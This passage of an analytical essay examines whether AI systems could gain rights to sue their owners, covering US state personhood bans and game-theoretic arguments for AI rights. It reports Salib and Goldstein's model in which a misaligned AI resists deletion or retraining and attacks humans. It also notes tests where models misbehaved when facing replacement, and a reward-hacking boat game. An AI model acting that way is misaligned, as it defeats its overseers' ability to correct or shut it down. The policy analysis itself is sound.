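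Sebo accepts that if AI systems don't matter morally, it would also be bad to spend scarce resources on them instead of on humans and other animals. On his sceptical figures, there is about a 95% chance that an AI system bringing a claim to court isn't a person.

One compromise is to give AI systems a share of full rights in proportion to the probability that they deserve them. *Debatable AI Persons*, an essay on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, argues that this would give the systems far less than they are owed if they deserve equality. It adds that if they don't, large numbers of them could still sway elections, and the interests of thousands of AI systems could outweigh those of hundreds of humans.

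If each of 100 million assistants counted for 3/64 of a person, the fraction Sebo uses, together they would count for as much as 4.7 million people. Sebo doesn't propose this calculation, and he allows that AI systems might have fewer and weaker interests than humans. But a small probability that each system is a person doesn't keep the total small if a company can create as many systems as it likes.

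### Too demanding or too disruptive?

The judges who ruled against Happy the elephant feared that recognising one animal's right would destabilise modern society. Sebo divides such worries into two objections: that personhood for insects and AI systems would demand too much of humans, and that it would disrupt the law too much.

Sebo has three answers to the first. Respecting the rights of AI systems may be less of a burden than people expect, because rights have exceptions. Humans have a right to life, but the law allows killing in self-defence and could allow the same against an AI system. Where the burden is heavy, it may still be worth bearing, since treating vulnerable humans properly is demanding too. And if society cannot bear the burden, Sebo concludes that the world is tragic, not that AI systems have no rights, just as the many humans whom legal systems fail today are still persons.

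He answers the second objection similarly. The law already treats adults and children as persons without making children pay taxes or adults attend school, so it could treat AI systems as persons and set different rules for them too. Calling them all persons might make them seem more alike than they are, but using separate words might hide real similarities. If "person" proved too confusing, lawmakers could use another term, such as "subject".

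The point about children is a good answer to the view that one right brings all the others. The point about tragedy is much less useful to a legislator, because she can accept that an AI system may deserve a hearing and still ask who would have to wait longer for theirs. Sebo partly concedes this when he says that people shouldn't attempt more for AI systems than they can achieve and sustain. By that standard, a legislature could protect AI systems through a regulator and keep the courts closed to them until it found an affordable way to hear their claims.

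### One lawsuit for a billion chatbots

Sebo suggests handling large numbers of claims by combining them. If a company uses billions of chatbots, a judge who can't hear each claim separately might hear them all at once, in "the ultimate class action lawsuit". Sebo admits that this might not be ideally just, but thinks it would be better than no hearing.

Because AI systems are easy to copy, it is worth working out how much time a joint suit would save. The figures below are invented to show the method. Suppose that:

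- a business runs 100 million assistants and erases the memories of a tenth of them each year, as subscribers leave;
- one erasure in a hundred breaks the ninety-day notice rule, which makes 100,000 breaches a year;
- every breach leads to a claim, and a separate claim takes a judge two hours, even if it fails;
- a joint suit takes 2,000 hours for the questions that all the claims share, plus five minutes to check each claimant;
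- a judge spends 1,500 hours a year on cases.

The second row of the table supposes that each assistant was running as fifty copies and that every copy can claim separately.

| Number of claimants | Judges needed for separate claims | Judges needed for one joint suit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 133 | 7 |
| 5 million | 6,667 | 279 |

The joint suit saves about 95% of the work in both cases, so copying weakens Sebo's idea less than one might expect. But copying still multiplies the remaining work by about forty, and these figures cover only one business. If the law counted fifty identical copies as one claimant, the joint suit would again need seven judges.

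If a court awarded damages for each copy of an AI assistant, anyone who stood to benefit could increase the award by copying the assistant before suing. A legislature could remove this incentive by setting a fixed sum for each unlawful erasure, however many copies it affected.

Deciding what counts as a copy would be harder. Alexander and Simon describe a language model as one unchanging structure with billions of short-lived, overlapping instances on different servers, each able to take on a range of personas. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. That would work for fifty copies made last week, but less well for two assistants that started out the same and then spent six years with different families.

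Joint suits are also least helpful in the case that opponents of AI rights fear most, claims against individual subscribers. A class action usually combines many claimants against one defendant or a few, such as a business that wiped 100,000 memories. If the notice rule applied to subscribers, there could be 100,000 defendants, and a court would have to consider separately why each one deleted an assistant.

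### Why two sides might attack each other

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, make a case for AI rights that doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer. They focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. They expect such systems to be misaligned by default, that is, to pursue goals people don't want, because nobody knows how to reliably give an AI system the goals its developer intends. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for hitting balloons along a boat-racing course in a video game. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same balloons, and ignored the race.

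Under present law, the developer owns such a system and can delete or retrain it at will. If the system shares 40% of the developer's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the developer has a strong reason to replace it. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals if someone deletes it or changes them. Its resistance would give humans, including governments, a stronger reason to shut it down.

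Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. In their model, an attack by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

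| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore attacks in either case, and humans reason the same way. Both sides end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on their order.

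Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't change this, because it already expects humans to delete or retrain it if they can. A limited protection might not change it either. Suppose the law forbids needless deletion but still lets the developer use nearly all of the AI's working time. In one version of the model, the AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The outcome is therefore stable, and nobody attacks.

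This peace is fragile, however. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of the gains would produce peace. The AI would need more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, and there would be only 3,999 to share. Humans would also profit from breaking the rule, so an AI might not trust them to keep it.

Salib and Goldstein think modest protections do little for human safety by themselves, and that letting AI systems sue, the step opponents fear, is more useful. Their view is awkward for anyone who wants to protect AI systems but stop well short of lawsuits.

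### How a power to sue could keep the peace

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring tort claims. For example, an AI might agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. At present, humans could take the vaccine and withhold the computing time, and the AI would have no legal remedy. If the AI could sue, both sides could trust the deal.

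The two sides couldn't enforce a contract not to attack each other, because whoever won the war could destroy the courts. Contracts for vaccines and computing time are small enough for a court to enforce. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, but only trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking a partner that was willing to trade.

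Even if AIs had these rights, peace wouldn't be guaranteed, because attacking is still the best response for a side that expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would also reduce this risk by showing the AI that humans intend to trade.

The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and tort claims so that nobody could force it into a bad bargain by threatening to damage it. The proposal would therefore let an AI system sue a developer that harmed it, which is the kind of lawsuit the slippery-slope objection warns about. Unlike the assistants in the court-load example, these claimants could pay filing fees, a practical advantage for the courts.

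Much depends on how patient the two sides are. The figure of 1,667 trades is based on the assumption that a trade years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, so attacking for 5,000 is better.

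With these payoffs, trade is the better choice only if its value falls by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. That limit isn't very restrictive if trades happen every day, since it allows a fall of about 20% a year. With one trade a month, it allows only about 0.7% a year. A risk that trading will end has the same effect as impatience, so an AI that expected the next legislature to repeal its rights might have little reason to wait for future trades. Larger trades would make peace easier to sustain.

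There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Religious conflict is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings may not apply to AI systems, which might be able to copy themselves and might expect to become far more capable than their human trading partners within a few years.

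### Rights they leave out, and how the bargain could fail

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that humans have. They think three kinds would make humans less safe:

- **Self-improvement.** If humans expected AI systems to become much more powerful soon, they would have a reason to attack first.
- **Reproduction.** Copies could quickly outnumber humans and coordinate with each other.
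- **Privacy.** An AI system could develop dangerous abilities in secret, and each side would find it harder to judge the other's strength.

They take no firm position on political rights. Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can enforce contracts in American courts even though they lack some or all political rights.

They also want AI systems to have duties. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require them to record how they use their computing power. An AI that owned nothing would have little to lose by breaking these rules, whereas a court could fine one that had property or bar it from certain trades. These duties partly answer critics who expect AI systems to use their first rights to win more, but they depend on regulators noticing when a very capable system breaks the rules.

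The bargain fails if an AI system becomes so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by going to war, or if humans have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain useful even if AI systems were better at every task. They compare the situation to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That half hour would otherwise earn her $500, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might pay humans to maintain its servers.

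The harm would depend on which resource the AI lacks. Humans need energy to live, but not computer chips. An AI that was short of energy might do better to take the world's supply and "let humans starve in the dark". More trade wouldn't fix this, because the humans it traded with would be using up the energy it needed.

The rights could also make AI systems richer, and the money could help a moderately powerful system become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights would delay a war that was already coming. This reply rests more on their assumptions than on evidence. If developers can align such systems or keep control of them, there may be no war to delay, and giving the systems money and lawyers would increase the overall risk.

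The model also treats humanity as one player. Salib and Goldstein themselves point out that a developer gets most of the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, while everyone shares the risk that it fights back. A single company could therefore end the peace for everyone else. Letting the AI sue that company would discourage this, if the AI preferred suing to retaliating.

The argument gives no reason to let a subscriber's assistant sue her today. Salib and Goldstein say that rights for systems humans can easily control, which included existing AI systems when they wrote, would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their argument concerns systems of roughly human-level ability, though they allow "large error bars in both directions". AI has advanced quickly, so where that level begins could matter soon.

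### Could humans switch off an AI system with rights?

Bengio, Harari, Suleyman and Tegmark all worry that AI rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. A lawsuit that delayed a shutdown could do far more harm than one that only took up a court's time. If they are right, the loss in the legislator's calculation might be enormous.

Alexander and Simon test the fear against the hardest case they can find, in which the law recognises an AI system as a natural person with fundamental rights. They leave aside AI systems that have only the legal status of a company, since states can already dissolve companies. Their argument has four steps:

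1. **Identify the right.** They suppose that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, comparable to a human's right to life. It would include protection from permanent deletion.
2. **Separate suspension from deletion.** If someone turns a system off but saves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, it can resume later. Suspension therefore restricts its liberty without ending its existence.
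3. **Balance the rights.** States already restrict people's liberty to protect others, through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary psychiatric commitment. Humans have a right to protection from catastrophic harm, and courts that balance rights look for the least restrictive measure that works. If suspension is enough to remove the danger, deletion is hard to justify.
4. **Follow a fair procedure.** American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing three things, under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). These are the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's own interest.

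In one respect, wrongly suspending an AI may do less harm than wrongly imprisoning a human. A prisoner experiences captivity and loses years of life, whereas a suspended AI experiences nothing and doesn't age.

Alexander and Simon sketch a way to handle dangerous AI persons. A trusted AI without personhood would monitor AI persons and temporarily disable any that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. The suspended system would be unconscious, so an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it. If the board kept it switched off, the government would have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion. A serious harm would lead to a trial. Deletion might be allowed as a sentence, but it would have to meet the standards for a death penalty.

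Their legal analysis mainly covers the United States, and their proposal applies to future systems. They don't think current language models qualify as persons, and they don't recommend building systems that would. A system that couldn't learn to act morally probably wouldn't qualify either, so rights wouldn't prevent people from switching it off. This would exclude some of the systems people fear most, but someone would first have to identify them.

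### Delay, mistakes and retraining

This proposal may partly reassure critics who fear delay, because the system is shut down before the hearing. Quarantine law is a precedent for acting quickly when the public is in danger. As long as a statute clearly allowed immediate suspension, a lawsuit would be about whether to switch the system back on.

Mistakes would be common if dangerous systems were rare. Suppose there are a million AI persons, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would suspend 99 dangerous systems and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the more than 10,000 cases before the board would be false alarms. Alexander and Simon say that predicting danger may be the most controversial part of their proposal, but they cite precedents, including *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld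 further confinement for some sex offenders because of the risk they posed.

The proposal also leaves a gap concerning developers. Constitutional due process mainly restricts governments, but at present models are usually switched off by their developers. If an AI person could bring tort claims, it might sue a developer that had suspended it to save money, even though the government could lawfully have suspended it for safety. A legislature would need to specify when a developer may switch off an AI system without anyone else's approval.

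Retraining is a more serious problem. Switching off a dangerous system doesn't correct it, and a company that wants to use the system again will usually have to change it. Alexander and Simon compare compulsory retraining to compulsory psychiatric treatment and want courts to give it the highest level of scrutiny. They note that Schwitzgebel calls it "brainwashing", though they think some kinds of retraining may be closer to education. If courts followed them, a developer might be able to suspend an AI person immediately but have to spend years seeking permission to retrain it.

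The critics' position is stronger on how harmful the claims would be. According to *Debatable AI Persons*, even partial legal protections would make it harder to shut down, test, confine and modify AI systems against their will. Alexander and Simon have a good answer on shutdown and confinement, but they say much less about testing, which requires running the system, often in situations designed to make it misbehave. They mention that an AI person might also have a right to privacy, which courts would have to balance against humans' need to inspect its internal workings, but they leave that question for later work.

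They do argue that rights could make a shutdown easier in practice. A system that expects deletion has reason to resist, while one with a legal guarantee that humans will switch it back on has less to lose by cooperating. They acknowledge that legal protections would add paperwork, but say most security professionals would prefer that to shutting down a system that resists.

Salib and Goldstein think an AI wouldn't trust a bare promise not to delete it. The promise might be more believable if it cost humans little to keep, and storage is fairly cheap. Anthropic has already committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But an AI with goals gains nothing from sitting in storage, and a guarantee of survival doesn't stop anyone from changing those goals. The guarantee would work best on a system that valued its own existence more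 than its other goals.

A ninety-day notice period before deletion raises few of these problems. If an assistant became dangerous, the business could switch it off immediately and keep its memory for ninety days. The main harm would be to the subscriber, who might not want details of her family's illnesses kept on a server after she had asked the business to erase them. If the rule also covered retraining, it could be much more harmful, because a business that found a dangerous fault in its assistants would have to wait ninety days before correcting it.

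## Do laws that ban AI personhood prevent such claims?

Personhood bans can stop a lawsuit in an AI system's own name, but courts already refuse to hear those lawsuits. Most of the bans don't affect companies that AI systems run, or regulators who enforce rules on how people treat AI. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as legal persons before a legislature agrees. A later legislature can repeal the bans.

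### What the laws and bills do

Four US states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) had banned AI personhood by 1 September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which also found that legislators in twelve states had introduced such bills since 2022.

Other counts differ for two reasons. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although it had become law in April. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, counts only Idaho and Utah, because North Dakota's legislators reduced their ban to a definition of "person" for interpreting state statutes. Tennessee's law, like North Dakota's, defines "person" to exclude AI, so only Idaho and Utah prohibit AI personhood outright.

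| State | What the text does | Does it deny sentience? | What else it excludes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | No | Animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects | Law since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" to exclude AI | No | Animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Courts, legislators and agencies may not "grant" or "recognize" AI personhood | No | Ten other categories, including animals, plants, land and weather | Law since May 2024 |
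| Tennessee | Defines "person" to exclude AI | No | Algorithms, software, hardware, machines | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio | Bars "any form of legal personhood" | Yes | Nothing | Not law by September 2026 |
| Missouri | One bill copies Utah's list; another declares AI systems "non-sentient entities" | The second does | The first covers Utah's other categories | Not law by September 2026 |

Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94–2 in March 2026 to bar AI from personhood, but that bill had not become law by September either.

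These laws are hard to write. Idaho's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have covered humans and corporations. Within a week its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, introduced a version that added "nonhuman" and preserved the status of existing kinds of company. North Dakota's original bill would have deliberately denied personhood to corporations and government bodies.

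Utah's statute, the most detailed of the four, defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual. An AI system in Utah therefore cannot have the legal status of a human or a company.

Tennessee's law passed 93–2 in the House and 26–6 in the Senate, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The site's summary of the enacted text mentions only the exclusion of AI from the term "person", but the law firm Orrick says the law also excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person". Even by Orrick's broader description, the law doesn't say that AI systems can't be conscious.

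The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent such claims. It declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company, and would make the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes. Its definition of "owner" includes anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, so a developer and a business could both qualify. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026.

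### Why sponsors want them

Sponsors of the newer bills mostly want to keep humans responsible for what AI systems do. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, wants courts to blame the human and "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he says that companies shouldn't be able to blame AI for accidents. Air Canada tried roughly this defense with its chatbot and lost, even though there was no personhood ban.

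Both men also mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. A spouse has legal powers, and supporters of the Ohio bill want to prevent an AI system from making medical or financial decisions for a human husband or wife. No jurisdiction currently lets anyone marry an AI system.

Religious belief is another common reason. Claggett cited *imago dei*, the doctrine that God made humans in his image. Mark Pody, one of the Tennessee sponsors, wanted to separate AI from "God-created life", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). His co-sponsor, Michele Reneau, mentioned AI chief executives, chatbots running for office, and people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to a chatbot.

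The fear that rights would spread appears less often, and mostly in the older laws. Scholars and reporters have quoted eight sponsors from seven states giving their reasons in hearings, interviews or press statements. Only two, Nichols in Idaho and Walt Brooks in Utah, clearly described personhood as spreading from one kind of thing to another, and both talked mainly about animals and nature. None of the eight described an AI system suing its owner.

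Nichols told a committee that a planned brothel in Texas had been about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman checked the story and found that a Canadian company had wanted to open a robot brothel in Houston in 2018, and that the city had banned it. There was no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots.

Nichols also said that Sandra, the orangutan from the Buenos Aires zoo, had brought her personhood with her to Florida. Liebman found no agreement saying so, and reports that an Argentine appeal court had already cancelled the part of the ruling that made Sandra a person. Liebman runs a university programme on justice for animals and strongly opposes these laws, but his corrections are based on public records.

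The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative think tank, expressed the concern about owners more clearly. It supported Nichols's first draft of the bill because, it wrote, property rights include the right to "own and control animals, natural resources, and technology". Nichols said farming businesses had brought the issue to her because they feared animal personhood would disrupt their work.

Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's law, said he wanted to protect the rights of human beings, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reported that he also believed groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress" and strip the courts of authority.

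Idaho's and Utah's votes split by party. Across both states, Republicans voted 162–5 in favour and Democrats 34–3 against. Tennessee's 93–2 vote for a ban that leaves out animals and rivers must have included many Democrats, so this kind of ban may be less divisive.

### Three lawsuits against an owner

Suppose three parties go to court. The friend of the deleted assistant sues the subscriber in the assistant's name. Ines's AI-run company, formed in another state, sues her for its unpaid bills. A regulator fines a business for erasing an assistant's memory without the ninety days' notice a new statute requires.

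| Law or bill | Stops the assistant's suit? | Stops the AI-run company's suit? | Stops the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Yes | Probably not | No |
| North Dakota | Yes, if a statute lets only a "person" sue | No | No |
| Utah | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Tennessee | Yes, if a statute lets only a "person" sue | No | No |
| Ohio's bill | Yes | Perhaps | Only if the rule depends on AI being sentient |
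| Missouri's sentience bill | Yes | Perhaps | Only if the rule depends on AI being sentient |
| Oklahoma's bill | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

**The assistant.** Idaho's ban, *Personhood Status* (Idaho Code, 2023), is in the chapter on who can be a party to a lawsuit, so a judge there would have an easy reason to dismiss the friend's complaint. The definitions of "person" in North Dakota and Tennessee would defeat an assistant that relied on a statute letting "any person" sue. They also rule out relying on a broad definition of "person", as Hobby Lobby did, but they have less effect on the common law. No state's ban controls who may sue under a federal statute.

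The bans are also vaguer than they look. Liebman asks what it means to deny personhood if, as Kurki argues, personhood is a bundle of separate entitlements. There are three possible readings:

- An AI system may not have *any* of the entitlements. But animals in Idaho and Utah already have some, such as protection from malicious killing, and the same laws deny personhood to animals.
- An AI system may not have *all* of them. This would prohibit very little, since even young children lack some.
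- An AI system may not have *enough* of them to count as a person. Neither law sets a number.

The assistant's suit needs only three of the nine entitlements on Kurki's list. On the second reading, or perhaps the third, a court could let the assistant sue and still deny that it was a person. A judge is unlikely to do this for a chatbot, but a legislature that wants to rule it out should expressly prohibit AI systems from suing.

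Ines's opponent is an AI-run company, and no enacted ban covers companies. AI Frontiers points out that the bans don't settle whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. Liebman quotes the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" for this reason.

Idaho's law could still leave the legal status of newer kinds of company open to challenge. It preserves the status of business entities that the state recognised before 1 July 2022, including LLCs. If Delaware creates its proposed "artificial intelligence company", a defendant in Idaho could argue that the law doesn't protect this type because Idaho didn't recognise it before that date. The argument is weak, because a company isn't itself an AI system, but it might delay a case.

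Ohio's bill addresses the problem more directly by voiding any appointment of an AI system as a manager of "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". That should be enough for a company formed in Ohio. For one formed elsewhere, an Ohio judge would have to decide whether the ban overrides the usual practice of applying the law of the state where a company was formed to its management. The bill also assigns any assets that an AI system manages to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. In Ines's case, that might be the company or Ines, and if it were Ines, she would owe the money to herself.

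When a regulator enforces the notice rule, the state is the plaintiff, and the assistant has no right to enforce the rule itself. Idaho and Utah have kept their animal cruelty laws alongside their bans on legal personhood, and prosecutors can still use those laws. During Utah's debate, Representative Norm Thurston supported the ban partly because the state already had ways to protect animals, while making them persons would create "a whole morass of problems", including guardianship.

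A statute that gave the assistant its own *right* to notice would be harder to defend in Utah, where the ban covers "legal rights". Ohio's bill could affect even a rule that only a regulator enforces. If the law declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes", an agency couldn't justify a regulation by arguing that they might suffer. It could still justify the notice period as protection for subscribers who delete an assistant by mistake.

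### What a ban adds

Utah's lawyers have played down the effect of its law. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which had represented Happy the elephant, asked a state court to strike the law down. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the group called the law vague and unconstitutional. It argued that legislators had taken over the courts' work by preventing judges from considering whether a nonhuman could be a person. It also warned that people might no longer be able to enforce trusts they had set up for their pets.

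In reply, *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (Utah Attorney General's Office, 2025) described the ban as merely writing down a long-standing principle. The state's lawyers pointed out that the law has no enforcement provision, that legislators can override common law, and that a future legislature can amend or repeal the ban. They also made a slippery-slope argument about animals, asking whether dolphins deserve rights more than dogs, whether dogs deserve them more than squirrels, and where ants rank. The judge dismissed the case in May 2025 as unsuitable for a court to decide, without ruling on whether the ban is constitutional.

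If the ban only restates existing law, it is useful because it stops judges from changing that law later. This matters most for slippery slopes that depend on precedent. An Idaho judge who found a chatbot's pleas convincing could not act on them. But American courts have almost always refused such claims, so the bans prevent rulings that few judges seemed likely to make.

The bans do much less to block the other ways that limited protections could lead to claims against owners. If people come to believe that AI systems suffer, they will elect legislators who believe it too, and those legislators can repeal the ban in the same bill that lets AI systems sue. The ban would at least force legislators to act openly, as Volokh's proposed promise about traffic cameras would. It could also slow the change in attitudes if people treat the law as evidence that AI systems have no interests.

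If the US Supreme Court ever held that an AI system was a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, as it did for corporations, the ruling would also override state bans such as Idaho's and Utah's. There is no sign of this happening, but of the ways AI could gain personhood, it would be the hardest for opponents of AI rights to reverse.

A ban could still be useful as part of a bargain over limited protections. Utah Senator Michael Kennedy objected to nonhuman personhood by asking how anyone would give a cow a driving licence, but he thought the legislature could grant the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. A legislator who wants the ninety-day notice rule but fears lawsuits could propose it alongside a personhood ban, with a regulator to enforce the rule and a clause denying AI systems the capacity to sue.

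### Critics and defenders

In the Regulatory Review essay, Tony Rost objects that none of these laws expires or requires a review, which leaves them with no built-in way to correct a mistake. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He proposes that bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review.

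The essay overstates the problem. It says the laws close the question permanently, although legislatures can repeal them. It also says they all deny that AI can be conscious, whereas Idaho's and Utah's deny only personhood. Its criticism applies much better to the bills in Ohio and Missouri. A sunset clause would also have a drawback for anyone who fears a slippery slope, because the ban could expire without any legislator voting to end it.

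Rost also worries that institutions may react more strongly than a law requires. In 1996 Congress barred the US public health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. The law didn't forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The AI bills don't restrict research money, so the comparison shows only that a similar side effect is possible.

Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, agree that people shouldn't be able to marry chatbots. They point out that people already can't marry animals, even though the law doesn't declare that animals have no feelings. They also think the bill's definition of AI is too broad, because it could cover a brain implant that restores someone's memory. Claggett has said he plans to tighten the definition.

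*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of the bills in all twelve states, argues that they probably wouldn't achieve what their sponsors want. For example, blocking lawsuits by AI systems wouldn't stop a child from becoming attached to a chatbot. AI Frontiers recommends narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting or on marriages between humans and AI systems. Its writers also think some kind of legal status might one day help courts hold AI agents accountable, though they don't think today's language models should have it.

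In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) criticises the reasoning behind the bans. Idaho and Utah treat embryos as human beings in parts of their criminal law because embryos are genetically human, and their legislators deny personhood to AI because it isn't. This test can't explain why both states recognise corporations as legal persons. When a senator pointed out the inconsistency to Nichols, she replied only that her bill wouldn't affect corporations.

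This inconsistency doesn't show that the bans are wrong. Kalantry also opposes AI personhood at present, arguing that AI systems have no morally relevant interests and that personhood could prevent people injured by AI from suing the developer. A legislature can reasonably grant personhood to companies because doing so is useful and deny it to AI systems because granting it would be harmful, even if its members explain their reasons badly.

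Defenders see the bans as a timely precaution. Terjesen and Ryall argue in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (2026) that philosophy, law and common sense all require denying AI legal personhood. Ehrett thinks treating AI as a tool is more defensible than comparing it to an animal, and wants legislators and courts to confirm that ordinary product-liability law applies. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says Ohio's bill would stop companies from blaming their AI agents.

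But denying an AI personhood doesn't settle who is liable for harm it causes. TechNet, a lobby group whose members include leading AI companies, opposes Ohio's bill and says existing law covers defective design. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told legislators that product-liability law generally doesn't cover software, because software isn't tangible. The law professor Michael Froomkin would rather states decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service. California addresses the sponsors' main worry more simply, by prohibiting defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, a rule that works whether or not the state also bans AI personhood.

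### Europe's "electronic persons"

American sponsors of bans fear that AI personhood would let companies escape liability, but in February 2017 the European Parliament thought it might help victims get paid. Its resolution on robotics asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, "electronic persons" status. The resolution did not propose letting robots sue their owners.

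The experts who signed the 2018 open letter against legal personhood for robots thought the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of legal personhood fitted robots. Giving robots the status of natural persons would imply human rights such as dignity and citizenship, while the company model assumes that humans represent and direct the legal person.

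An expert group advising the Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2019, for practical reasons. It found no need to make autonomous systems legal persons, because existing people or organisations could take responsibility for any harm. A victim also couldn't collect anything from a robot unless it had its own money, which would have to come from the manufacturers and operators the victim could otherwise sue.

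The Parliament accepted this view in October 2020. In a resolution on liability for AI, it said that AI systems don't need legal personality because harm from them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The EU then adopted a product-liability directive in 2024, which makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. The directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

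The European Parliament dropped the idea of AI personhood within four years without banning it. Neither of its resolutions was binding, and it could take up the idea again. It changed course because holding manufacturers and operators liable solved the original problem with less new law.

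## Which protections could AI systems have without a power to sue?

AI systems could have many protections without a power to sue, from rules that developers set for themselves to legal duties that only a regulator can enforce. A legislature could also let a human guardian bring a few listed claims, which would be a narrow power to sue. Economic rights are harder to separate from lawsuits, because a right to make contracts is of little use to someone who can't enforce them.

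To compare the designs, suppose a developer must keep a retired model's weights for ten years but deletes them in the third year. The consequences depend on where the obligation came from.

### Rules that developers set for themselves

In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users in its chat app. The models were supposed to do this only as a last resort, and not if the user seemed at risk of harming themselves or someone else. The user could start a new conversation straight away. Anthropic said it was unsure whether its models had any moral status, but considered this an easy precaution to take.

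In November 2025, it also promised to preserve the weights of publicly released models and to interview models when it retired them, though it did not commit to acting on the preferences they expressed. The models' possible welfare was one reason. The others were that some models had behaved badly in tests when they expected to be replaced, and that some users were attached to the old versions.

A company can adopt or drop rules like these quickly, and a model has no legal claim if the company drops them. But a published promise can have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has often acted against companies that broke their privacy promises. It might do the same if a developer misled customers about preserving a model, though the model would gain nothing from the case.

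### Duties that only the state enforces

A legislature could turn the promise into law and leave enforcement to a regulator or prosecutor, as most animal cruelty laws do. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) suggests that similar laws could ban the wanton destruction of social robots in order to protect human sensibilities rather than the robots.

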